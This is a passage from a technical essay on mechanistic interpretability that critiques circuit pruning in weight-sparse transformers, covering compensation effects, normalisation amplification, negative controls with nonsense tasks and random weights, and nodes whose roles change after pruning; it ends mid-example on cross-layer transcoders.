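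Trained models contain large opposing contributions, such as those of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Chan and colleagues explain why such components can mislead. A model may use a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply, along with components that suppress it. On prompts where the rule works, the suppression only hurts performance. An explanation that leaves out the suppressing components therefore makes the rule look more effective than it is in the model, which can offset the performance lost by omitting other components.

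In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that some individual neurons in a model's last MLP layer partly cancel the output of earlier attention heads. When they ablated a head, these neurons often cancelled less. Suppose, for example, that an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response, leaving $0.3x$. A circuit that keeps the first component and ablates the second adds the full $x$, more than three times as much, with half the nodes.

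In the discussion under the appendix to *Causal Scrubbing*, a reader proposed comparing outputs instead of losses. The reader imagined a network that has learned $\sin(x)$, scored on examples whose labels are all zero. A subnetwork that computes $\cos(x)$ has the same mean squared error over a full cycle, one half, but comparing the two outputs at each $x$ would show that the functions differ.

The reply in the same discussion was that close outputs don't fix the problem either. Suppose the model computes

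$$f(x) = \sin(x) + \sin(x) - \sin(x).$$

A circuit made of one $\sin(x)$ component matches the model at every $x$, so comparing their outputs can't distinguish them, even on new inputs. The circuit also passes the removal test, because removing its component from the model leaves $\sin(x) - \sin(x) = 0$. But the two components it leaves out matter too. Removing the other positive component from the model also reduces the output to zero, and removing the negative one doubles it.

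### Amplification by layer normalisation

Unlike in the examples so far, a component's contribution in a transformer depends on which other components are kept, because the final layer normalisation rescales whatever is left in the residual stream.

Suppose ten nodes each write 0.5 in the direction that favours the right answer, and the whole residual stream has a norm (length) of 25. Together they write 5, so the correct direction has a share of 5/25 = 0.2 after normalisation. Suppose we then ablate nearly everything except one of these nodes, and the norm falls to 1. The node still writes 0.5, but its share is now 0.5/1 = 0.5, two and a half times the share that all ten had before. If the logit difference is ten times the share, it rises from 2 to 5, and the loss falls from 0.127 to 0.007.

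With the original scale of 25, the single node's share would be 0.02 and the loss would be 0.60, not much better than guessing. Reaching a loss of 0.15 would take all ten nodes.

Drori ran this comparison on real models. For each batch of prompts, he ran the original model, saved the number by which each normalisation step divided, and made the pruned model divide by the same numbers. As the argument predicts, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger, so the circuits found without freezing these scales were small partly because of the amplification. But freezing the scales did not reliably make the circuits generalise better, so rescaling can't be the whole problem.

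Even ablating a single head can have this effect. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the right token's logit $\ell$ as

$$\Delta \ell = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d,$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the numbers by which the last normalisation divides before and after the ablation, and $\Delta d$ is the change in what the head itself contributes. The formula assumes that no later component reacts to the ablation. Take a logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.5, and a ratio $S/S'$ of only 1.02. Removing the head should cost 0.5, but the first term gives back 0.30 and the second takes away 0.51, so the logit falls by just 0.21. A 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution.

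They measured the ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. It was above 1 on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many heads and models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat this as a rough guide because the measurements are so noisy. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation.

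Drori used zero ablation, which tends to shrink the stream most, so the amplification may be weaker in Gao and colleagues' mean-ablated circuits. It doesn't disappear, because Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation step, and Rushing and Nanda note that the same mechanism applies to it. Even if someone froze the last normalisation, the scale that Gao and colleagues fit to the final logits could supply much of the missing amplification.

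Rescaling can also affect a search that ranks nodes by gradients. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that ordinary gradients include the compensation from normalisation and therefore underestimate how much a component matters. It corrects this by treating the scale as a constant when computing gradients.

But rescaling does not explain all compensation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for the backup name movers in GPT-2 small by ablating the regular name movers and checking which other heads then contributed more. With the scales frozen, the known backup heads kept 81% of this growth, so most of it was real compensation rather than an effect of rescaling. Rescaling had been inflating the other heads' growth, and freezing the scales lowered their average from about zero to slightly below zero, which made the backup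 heads easier to pick out.

Models without layer normalisation may allow a cleaner test. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) shows that fine-tuning can replace every layer normalisation step in GPT-2 models with a linear transformation, with little drop in performance. A circuit search on one of these models could not exploit variable rescaling. However, the fine-tuned models differ systematically from the originals, so the result would not automatically apply to the originals.

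### Rules that agree on every prompt

Two circuits that follow different rules can also have the same loss because no prompt in the set makes their outputs differ. Suppose that features A and B are either both present or both absent in every prompt used for pruning. A circuit that outputs yes when A is present then gives the same answers as one that checks only for B, one that requires both, and one that accepts either. Collecting more prompts of the same kind doesn't help, because none of them contains one feature without the other.

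The number of rules compatible with the prompts grows very fast with the number of features. Ten yes/no features have 1,024 possible combinations. If all ten always occur together, the prompts cover only two of these combinations and leave the right answer open on the other 1,022, so $2^{1{,}022}$ different yes/no rules get a perfect score. Most of these rules are implausible, but the loss alone gives no basis for preferring the plausible ones. In Drori's simplified IOI prompts, for example, matching the first name's gender and choosing the opposite of the second name's gender always give the same pronoun, so the loss can't distinguish these two rules.

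Stricter tests on the same prompts may not help. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated in the data. New prompts can resolve this ambiguity, unlike the one in the sine example, but the researcher has to think of prompts where the two features differ.

### What a search does with coincidences

Proposing one circuit in advance and then measuring its loss gives some protection against this, since a wrong circuit would need luck to score well. But a search tries many circuits and keeps the one with the best score, so it is likely to find even a rare coincidence that improves the score. Gao and colleagues' automatic tuner adds another round of selection.

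The five-component example makes the bias easy to calculate. With Gao and colleagues' penalty of $\lambda$ per node, the objective is $0.127 + 5\lambda$ for the full set of components and $0.049 + \lambda$ for the +3 component alone, so the single component scores better for any positive $\lambda$. The −4 component has the largest effect of the five, yet this search would never keep it, because adding it to any circuit raises the loss and adds another $\lambda$ to the penalty. The objective therefore penalises a complete account of the model.

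The same choice arises when a search ranks edges by score. Hanna and colleagues note that always taking the edges with the highest signed scores would give a better-performing circuit but discard components that matter because of their negative effect.

The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* gives a more elaborate example. A model has to guess the last bit of a number's hash (a scrambled version of the number), which it cannot compute. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The model maximizes its expected score by guessing in easy rounds and abstaining in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points per round.

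Under the false explanation that the model can compute the answer in hard rounds, causal scrubbing swaps inputs that should produce the same answer. Half the time, it replaces a hard input with an easy one on which the model outputs the correct bit for the hard round. The average score is then about 2.6, ten times the model's actual score, because the swaps add information that the model never had. The appendix concludes more generally that searching for hypotheses that predict the observed score does not reliably produce true ones.

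A similar bias appears in cross-layer transcoders, which are trained to stand in for a model's MLP layers and which researchers use to trace how the model reaches an answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* showed, in a toy model whose true circuit was known, that these transcoders can rewrite a computation with several successive steps as a sum of one-step computations. The result matches the model's behaviour but misrepresents how the model produces it.

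A circuit with a lower loss than the full model is a warning sign. Either the search has left out components that were raising the model's loss, or the ablation itself is lowering the loss. Leaving those components out may be harmless if they mainly serve other prompts, but they are still part of what the model does on these prompts. Researchers can easily miss this sign when they prune to a fixed target, because a circuit loss of 0.15 looks the same whether the full model's loss is 0.05 or 0.70. They should report the model's loss on the same prompts next to the circuit's.

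### Whether a small circuit can be a fluke

Defenders of pruning have a good reply to much of this. Masks that reach low loss by coincidence are easy to find among all possible masks, but they should be rare among very small circuits like those of Gao and colleagues.

Limiting a circuit's size can make it very unlikely to pass a test by chance. A model with 10,000 nodes has $2^{10{,}000}$ possible masks, but only about $2^{131}$ of them keep exactly 12 nodes. If every wrong circuit answers yes/no prompts by flipping a coin, each has a $2^{-300}$ chance of getting 300 unrelated prompts right. The expected number of flukes is then $2^{9{,}700}$ among all masks, but $2^{-169}$, or effectively none, among the 12-node circuits. A 12-node circuit that passes such a test has therefore almost certainly picked up something real.

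Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components matter far more than the rest, so a search will usually still find the important ones even when compensation hides much of their effect. They add that the search may wrongly include or exclude borderline components.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are unrelated, but task prompts usually aren't. In Drori's pronoun task, the right answer depends only on which of ten names appears. A circuit that responds only to the name therefore has to get just ten binary choices right, however many prompts the researcher writes. Under the same coin-flip assumption, about $2^{121}$ of the 12-node circuits would pass by chance. That number isn't realistic, since most subgraphs produce no sensible answer. But the coin-flip assumption also leaves out one way a small circuit can pass. Many nodes may carry information about gender because the model uses it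 elsewhere, and a search can connect such a node to the output even if the model doesn't use that node for this task.

The reply also depends on the assumption that a circuit is small because the mechanism is simple. In the normalisation example, one node could have the same effect as ten because the ablation had shrunk the stream. Drori found larger circuits when the scales were frozen, which suggests that something like this happened in his models. If pruning makes a circuit small in this way, the circuit's size isn't evidence that the pruning worked.

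Even with varied prompts and frozen scales, a small circuit might do the task well without being how the model does it. The single $\sin(x)$ component is as small and simple as a circuit can be, and it doesn't match the model by chance, but it is only one of three components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes underspecified explanations from overdetermined behaviour. An explanation is underspecified when many candidates fit the data equally well, and restricting the candidates, for example to small ones, reduces that problem. A behaviour is overdetermined when the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce it. Requiring a small circuit then only selects one of these mechanisms. To find out which the model relies on, a researcher has to intervene on the others too.

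The argument from size is strongest when the model has few alternative routes to the answer. Weight-sparse training may well help, because each node has few connections. Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit leaves out only 32 of its main components' edges, so a researcher could check them one by one.

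## Control tests with nonsense tasks and untrained networks

Researchers can use a negative control, a standard method in science, to measure how often a search finds circuits by accident. They run the whole procedure on a case where there is nothing to find, such as a task the model never learned or a network with random weights.

If the search also finds small circuits with a low loss in these cases, finding one on the real task is weak evidence of a mechanism. How weak depends on the ratio

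$$\frac{P(\text{low loss}\mid\text{mechanism})}{P(\text{low loss}\mid\text{no mechanism})}.$$

Suppose a search reaches the target loss on 95% of the tasks for which the model has a mechanism. If it succeeds on 5% of the tasks for which the model has none, a success multiplies the odds that the model has a mechanism by 19. If it succeeds on 90% of those tasks, a success multiplies the odds by only 1.06.

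*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a control of this kind. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Under the standard analysis of the time, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

### A nonsense version of the pronoun task

Drori ran such a control in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. He kept the pronoun prompts but changed the correct answer to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is" and "when rita went to the woods, when". The model was trained on children's stories, which would not have taught it to continue sentences this way.

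Because this loss covers the whole vocabulary, the circuit also had to rank "is" or "when" above "he", "she" and every other word. The pruning algorithm still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% on the "right" word. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

Drori finds the difference in size somewhat reassuring. If the search could build any behaviour with equally few nodes, the circuits for the real and nonsense tasks would be about the same size. The real task needed only a third as many nodes, so something in the trained model makes that task easier to build a circuit for, and a circuit's size gives some information about the model.

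But 30 nodes is still very few, even fewer than the roughly 100 nodes in the circuits Drori found for the *real* pronoun task with mean ablation. A researcher who saw only this circuit and its loss would have no reason to doubt it. So no fixed number of nodes can separate genuine circuits from spurious ones, and a control is only informative if it uses the same ablation as the real search.

The model has some of what the nonsense task requires. It represents the gender of names, and it must have ways of outputting "is" and "when", which are common words. It presumably lacks a connection that makes the output depend on the gender. The search could create that connection by choosing which nodes to ablate, so low loss doesn't show that the model itself makes such a connection, on either the nonsense task or the real one.

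A stricter control would also shuffle the names, so that "is" follows Leo, Mia, Kim, Peter and Rita, for example, and "when" follows the other five. Of the 252 ways to assign the two words to five names each, only two follow gender. If the search also found 30-node circuits for the other 250, it could not be relying on a ready-made gender signal alone. Drori reports only one nonsense task, and another pair of words might need 15 or 60 nodes.

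### How much a choice of 30 nodes can encode

It may seem odd that on/off choices alone can produce a new behaviour, but a mask can hold a lot of information. In a model with 10,000 nodes, the number of circuits with exactly 30 nodes is

$$\binom{10{,}000}{30}\approx 2^{291},$$

so picking one of them takes about 291 bits. Specifying the nonsense task takes far fewer. Assigning one of two words to each of ten names takes 10 bits, and choosing the two words from a vocabulary of 4,096 takes another 24. That makes 34 bits in total, about an eighth of what the mask can hold. Even a 10-node mask holds 111 bits.

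The 291 bits are an upper limit on what selection can encode. With $2^{291}$ masks, a search can produce at most $2^{291}$ different behaviours, so it can't fit every possible task whose description is longer than 291 bits. But this doesn't guarantee that a mask exists for any particular task, even one with a short description. If no node carried any information about the name, all $2^{291}$ circuits would treat Leo and Mia alike. Whether a suitable mask exists depends on what the nodes compute, so finding out requires an experiment.

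When a network already holds the relevant information, very few bits can be enough to select a subnetwork that performs a task. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, searched the language model BERT for subnetworks that could identify parts of speech or the grammatical structure of a sentence. In their coarsest search, they either kept or removed each of 72 weight matrices as a whole, which takes 72 bits to specify, and accuracy on both tasks was high. However, they also trained a classifier on top of the subnetwork, and the 72 bits don't include what it learned.

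### Masks over random weights

The other kind of control keeps the task but uses a network without the mechanism. Drori's worry came partly from earlier work on image classifiers, which showed that masks can perform well even on untrained networks.

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, froze small networks at their random initial weights and trained only a mask. Each weight had a probability of staying on, which gradient descent adjusted to improve the network's classifications. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the masked random network reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for the same network with trained weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best masked network reached 65.4%, compared with 75.4% after ordinary training. Both datasets have ten classes, so guessing would give about 10%.

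Zhou and colleagues raised their result from 65.4% to 71.7% by scaling up the surviving weights in each layer to make up for the missing ones. Layer normalisation helps a pruned transformer in a similar way, though it isn't added for that purpose.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, did the same on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. They gave every weight a score, kept the top 30% in each layer, and trained only the scores. Because the on/off step is flat, they used an approximate gradient, as Gao and colleagues did. In a random Wide ResNet-50, a large image network, they found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights that matches the 73.3% accuracy of a trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights. The full Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1% when trained.

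Ramanujan and colleagues explain this with a counting argument. Let $q$ be the tiny probability that a given random subnetwork happens to be close enough to a good trained network, and let $S$ be the number of subnetworks. The probability that none of them is close enough is roughly

$$(1-q)^S,$$

which approaches zero as the network gets wider and $S$ grows. This treats the subnetworks as independent even though they share weights, so it is only a rough intuition. But the experiments fit it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, around the point where the number of possible subnetworks peaks. Making the random network wider also helped when the number of kept weights stayed the same.

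Transformers give similar results. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, built a translation model by applying different masks to a single layer of random weights. With fixed, pretrained word embeddings, the model reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one benchmark and 92% of a larger one's on another.

But choosing these masks allows far more freedom than choosing a small circuit. Specifying which 30% of Wide ResNet-50's 69 million weights to keep takes about 61 million bits, compared with 291 for the 30-node circuit. The random-weight results show that selection alone can produce a working classifier, but not that selecting only 12 or 30 nodes can. Drori's nonsense-task test is more relevant to small circuits because it used the same kind of search and found a circuit of similar size.

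### The lottery-ticket objection

A commenter on Drori's post asked whether the random-weight results were just the lottery ticket hypothesis. The commenter argued that anyone who searches through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but that this doesn't mean looking at a screw tells you nothing about its purpose.

Drori replied that the lottery ticket hypothesis is about subnetworks that are then *trained*, and the reader conceded the point. In the original experiment, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, researchers train a network, remove its smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values and train again. The "winning ticket" is a good starting point for training. In the random-weight results Drori had cited, the weights never change, so the search has to find a subnetwork that already works. In terms of the analogy, a lottery ticket is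 a piece of metal close enough to a screw to be worth machining, which is much easier to find than a finished screw.

The original objection is partly right, because a subnetwork that does the task does compute the answer, and studying it can reveal how. Drori's nonsense circuit, for example, turns a name's gender into "is" or "when". But interpretability researchers want to know what the subnetwork was doing in the full model, and it may never have done the task there.

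### Controls in circuit research

Some circuit researchers had run controls like these before Drori. In their paper on ACDC, Conmy and colleagues scrambled a two-layer transformer by permuting the weights inside its attention heads. This destroys what the network has learned but preserves properties such as the average size of its activations, so the scrambled network is a closer comparison than one with fresh random weights. They then searched the scrambled network for circuits that reproduced the *trained* network's outputs on induction, the task of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

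All three search methods that Conmy and colleagues tested did significantly better on the trained network than on the scrambled one, so all of them were detecting something real. But two of them, a mask-learning method adapted from Cao and colleagues and a method that ranks heads by gradients, also had some success on the scrambled network. This happened mainly with zero ablation, though mask learning also had some success with resample ablation. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. Drori's search also combined a learned mask with zero ablation.

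Cao and colleagues had themselves compared the trained BERT with two randomised versions, one of which kept the trained word embeddings. The scores are out of 100:

| Task | Trained BERT | Random except for word embeddings | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Grammatical structure | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

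The first row shows why a high score means little without a control. A word's part of speech depends mostly on the word itself, so a subnetwork can do well even if the layers above the embeddings contribute almost nothing. The subnetworks were also concentrated in particular layers of the trained model, but spread evenly across layers in the model with random layers.

Two newer controls, neither involving circuits, had mixed results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested whether probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer of BERT easily beat chance, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in three language models, then repeated the search on versions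 with random weights. Of 175 features, it found none in two of the random models and 11 in the third, so the search mostly passed the control.

A common but weaker control is to compare a circuit with random circuits of the same size. Zhang's circuits agreed with the image classifier they came from on about 90% of images, compared with at most 67.9% for random ones. This shows that the choice of nodes matters, but not whether the search would also have succeeded if there were no mechanism to find, because nobody optimised the random circuits.

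### Reporting a control

The most useful numbers to report are the circuit sizes for the real task and the control task at the same loss. For example, about 10 nodes for the real task against about 30 for the control is informative if both circuits have a loss near 0.05, but not if the 10-node circuit has a loss of 0.15 and the 30-node circuit 0.05. A curve of size against loss for each task is even better, since the gap may depend on the target loss. Both searches also need the same ablation and the same amount of tuning. If the control search is tuned less, its circuits could be larger because the search was worse.

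A single control run can also mislead. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ablated randomly chosen attention heads in the language model Pythia 1B as a control for ablating the heads it had identified. With one random seed, the model's score on an induction test rose from 4% to 36%. With eight more seeds, the score averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28%.

With several controls, a researcher can calculate how unusual the real circuit is. If $B$ is the number of control tasks and $k$ is the number of them with circuits at least as small as the real one, the general formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* becomes

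$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

If none of 20 nonsense tasks has a circuit as small as the real task's, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. Drori's single comparison can't give a $p$ below 1/2.

A circuit search that never finds anything would pass every negative control, so researchers also need a positive control, a case where they know a mechanism exists. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* trains small models on a task in which a cue word determines whether to copy a token from earlier in the text or look up a memorised answer. Before any circuit search, an ablation test must confirm that the two behaviours rely on separate groups of components. Ablating one group must lower the score on its own behaviour by at least 0.5 and change the score on the other behaviour by no more than 0.1.

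## Comparing nodes and attention patterns before and after pruning

To find out whether a particular circuit is an accident of the search, a researcher has to run the same prompts through the original and pruned models and compare what each kept node and attention head does in both. Control tests can't show this for a single circuit.

The two runs can differ because the kept nodes compute on altered inputs in the pruned model. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion, and partly undid it by restoring signals from the intact model. The cause of a difference is fairly easy to trace in a weight-sparse model because each node has few inputs. If all of a node's inputs are in the circuit and keep their values, only normalisation can change the node's value.

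A useful comparison includes the sign of each node's activation, the tokens that activate it, and whether its value at the final position predicts the answer. The final position matters most in the last layer, because no later attention layer can move information to it from elsewhere in the prompt. For each head, the comparison should include how much the final token attends to every earlier token. These measurements take two forward passes per prompt and no new search.

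In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori reports four such mismatches, one in an attention pattern and three in individual nodes.

### A head that no longer selects the name

The attention case comes from the pronoun task ("when mia was at the park, she"). All the attention nodes in the circuit belong to head 7 of layer 1, the second and last layer (counting from 0). Before pruning, the head attends strongly from the final token to the name, which makes sense for a head that looks up a person's gender.

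The circuit keeps some of this head's values but none of its queries or keys. A head computes its attention pattern by applying a softmax to the products of queries and keys. Zero ablation makes every product zero, so at the last of $n$ tokens the weight on each position $j$ is

$$A_{nj}=\frac{e^0}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^0}=\frac{1}{n}.$$

The pruned head therefore reads equally from every token in the prompt.

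The pruned circuit still gets the pronoun right because its two value nodes fire strongly on names, one for each gender, and very weakly on everything else. The head averages over the whole prompt, but only the name adds much to the average. Suppose the name has a value of −4 in an eight-token prompt. With uniform attention, the head passes on −0.5. With 80% of its attention on the name, it would pass on −3.2. The pruned signal is weaker but has the right sign, and the final layer normalisation can amplify it.

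Drori concludes that the circuit misses a crucial part of what the original model does, and that the original model could not have used the circuit's shortcut. The circuit does misrepresent head 7, which selects the name in the original model but selects nothing in the pruned one. It is less clear whether the original model depends on that selection. If the two value nodes are just as specific to names in the original model, uniform attention would still move the name's gender to the last token, along with whatever the head's other value channels pick up from the remaining tokens. Forcing the head's attention pattern to be uniform in the otherwise intact model and measuring the pronoun loss could settle this. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on their string-closing circuit, replacing a head's query with a constant in the full model.

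Switching to mean ablation would not by itself restore the pattern. If every position gets the same average key, each query's products with the keys are still equal, so its attention weights are too. Mean ablation might, however, make the search less likely to drop the keys.

### Nodes that change roles

| Node | Task | In the original model | In the pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1651, in layer 0 | IOI | Positive on male names | Negative on female names |
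| 244, attention output in layer 1 | IOI | Final value does not depend on the first name | Positive if the first name is female, negative if it is male |
| 1455, MLP output in layer 1 | Question marks | Final value does not predict whether the sentence is a question | Negative on questions, near zero on other sentences |

Node 1455 is the most convincing case. It writes to the stream after the last MLP layer, so only the final normalisation comes between it and the logits. In the pruned model, it classifies whether the sentence is a question. But if its value at the last token in the original model is unrelated to whether the sentence is a question, it can't be what raises the logit of the correct punctuation mark in that model.

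The argument has a small gap for node 244 because the node's output also feeds the last MLP layer, where a signal that is uninformative alone could still matter in combination with another. But before pruning, the node can't play the same role as in the pruned model, where it detects the gender of the first name and directly suppresses "him" when that name is female.

Node 1651 is a weaker example than it looks. Drori finds it strange that the node marks male names before pruning and female names afterwards, but the change could be just a constant offset on names. If the original values are 1 for male names and 0 for female names, and the pruned values are 0 and −1, male names are higher by 1 in both models and the node separates the genders equally well. Zero ablation could produce such an offset by removing an input that fires on every name. Whether the offset matters depends on how later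 nodes use the value. A node that takes a weighted sum could correct for it with its bias, but a neuron that passes only positive values would respond to male names in the original model and to nothing in the pruned one.

Drori's own explanation of the IOI circuit, which uses activations only from the pruned model, shows how easily labels can mislead. It centres on an attention-output node in layer 1 that matches the description of node 244. The label is accurate in the pruned model, but someone who monitored node 244 in the original model to see which gender it was tracking would get a reading unrelated to the first name.

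Changing the node's value by hand might not expose the mistake either. Pruning doesn't change the weights from node 244 to the output, so raising the node's value in the original model should still push "him" down. The experiment would appear to confirm the label, but it would test only what the node could do with a signal it doesn't normally receive. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits often contain nodes corresponding to natural concepts, but this claim applies to the original model only if the nodes track those concepts in the unpruned network. They checked this for the output channel of their string-closing head, so that label is better supported.

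### What four examples leave open

Drori chose these examples by hand and does not report how many nodes kept their roles. The circuits he explains in detail all come from the model with 1,024 residual channels, and he inspected the others less carefully. So the examples show that pruning can change a node's role, but not how often it does.

Zero ablation may also have made the changes larger. Mean ablation replaces an input with its average rather than with zero, which makes offsets like the one in node 1651 less likely. Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but a commenter on his post had generally found the opposite. The commenter also called the comparison of nodes and attention patterns "very crisp".

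Pruning can change a node's activations without changing its role. When pruning shrinks the residual stream, normalisation scales up what is left, so a node's values might all double while the same prompts still activate it. There is no agreed standard for how large a change should disqualify a node's label.

Drori tried one numerical test of faithfulness. He ablated each node in the original model, ranked the nodes by how much the task loss rose, and checked how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit he looked at scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on most tokens and had no obvious meaning, and he suspects that they mainly keep activations in their normal range, much like a constant bias. A circuit that omits such nodes might still be a good explanation, so he doubts that this score measures the right thing. The score also depends only on whether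 a node is in the circuit, so nodes 244 and 1455 would raise it if they ranked highly, even though their roles had changed.

### Measuring the change

*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) illustrates that the choice of statistic matters. It examines how pruning GPT-2 small affects the known IOI circuit. In one version, they removed the 30% of MLP neurons with the smallest input weights and kept all 26 of the circuit's attention heads. Accuracy on IOI fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, well below the 50% that guessing would give.

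The name movers had started to copy the wrong name. One of them gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and only 5% to the correct one. Their combined direct contribution to the logit difference fell from +3.58 to −1.10. Yet the average entropy of the model's attention patterns, which measures how spread out they are, rose only from 2.01 to 2.19 nats. A head that attends sharply to the wrong name has about the same entropy as one that attends sharply to the right name, so a comparison has to record *where* each head attends. In this case the poor accuracy would have revealed the problem, but accuracy would not reveal it in a circuit pruned to a low task loss.

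A proposed check, which is not an established method, is to compute the correlation between each kept node's activations in the original and pruned models. Correlation ignores harmless changes of scale. It should be low for nodes 244 and 1455 at the final position. For node 1651, it depends on which tokens the researcher includes. With the values assumed above, it is 1 over name tokens alone but 0.11 over a ten-token prompt with one male name, one female name and zeros elsewhere. The researcher therefore has to choose the positions before making the comparison.

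A second metric could measure the node's role directly. For random pairs of prompts with different answers, it would be the fraction of pairs in which the node's final value is higher on the prompt whose answer it is supposed to favour. A node with no information scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. If a node scores 0.5 in the original model and 0.99 in the pruned one, it acquired its role through pruning.

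For attention, a simple measure is

$$d=\frac{1}{2}\sum_j\big|A^{M}_{nj}-A^{C}_{nj}\big|,$$

where $A^M$ and $A^C$ are the patterns in the original and pruned models. It runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with no overlap. In the eight-token example, with 80% of the original attention on the name and uniform attention after pruning, $d$ is 0.675. It would be tempting to weight each position by the size of the value that the head reads there, since attention to a zero has no effect. But the kept values in Drori's circuit are large only on the name, so the weighted patterns would look almost identical and the measure would miss the mismatch.

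Researchers could set a threshold using models whose mechanism they already know. Ablating everything outside the true circuit would show how much a node's activations change even when the circuit is right. They could then report the scores of all kept nodes, on prompts the search never used, to avoid hand-picking examples.

### Labels that hold across the training data

Pruning cannot have created labels that were taken from the intact model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights have meanings that hold across the whole training distribution, not just on one task. They studied one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's replication, and the small dense language model Pythia-70m.

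They set one weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then used the passages containing these tokens to write up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short Python function. One rule was that the token is "import" or "from".

To score a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule holds. Let $L_0$ be the model's normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ holds. Then

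$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}.$$

They also computed the recovery for the opposite rule, $\neg f$, which restores the weight everywhere else. The score is the smaller of $\text{recovery}(f)$ and $1-\text{recovery}(\neg f)$. For example, removing a weight might raise the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule holds leaves 0.0001 of that increase, and restoring it elsewhere leaves 0.0008, the recoveries are 0.9 and 0.2, so the score is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and covers no more than half of all tokens. Without that limit, the language model could pass by proposing a rule that covers nearly every token.

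A rule can pass by chance on the text it was based on, so they scored each rule again on ten new samples. Under the stricter test, the average over these samples must pass reliably.

| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
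| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models grows from at most about threefold to more than sixfold. This supports weight-sparse training in a way that small circuits cannot, because nobody pruned these models for a task before testing the labels. It also fits Drori's view that his results count against the pruning algorithm but provide little evidence about the training.

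Most nonzero weights fail even in the sparse models. Some may fail only because the rules can't easily express meanings such as "this phrase refers to a person", or anything that depends on a long stretch of text. The pass rates also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the four models' ranking stays the same. A rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it contributes. For example, a weight that matters on every opening quotation mark may help to close strings or do something else.

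The same score could test a circuit's node labels. A researcher would ablate a node in the original model everywhere except where it should matter according to its label, then measure how much of the loss is recovered.

### Transcoders that skip a step

Pruning is not the only method that can match a model's outputs with different internals. Cross-layer transcoders, the trained stand-ins for MLP layers, can do so even when the outputs agree on every possible input. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a two-layer network built by hand to compute

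$$(a \text{ XOR } b)\ \text{AND}\ (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which a pair can differ. One of them computes $\text{ReLU}(a-b-1)$, for instance, which is 1 when $a=1$ and $b=-1$ and 0 otherwise. A single neuron in the second layer adds the four results, subtracts 1 and keeps the total if it is positive. It is active only when both pairs differ.

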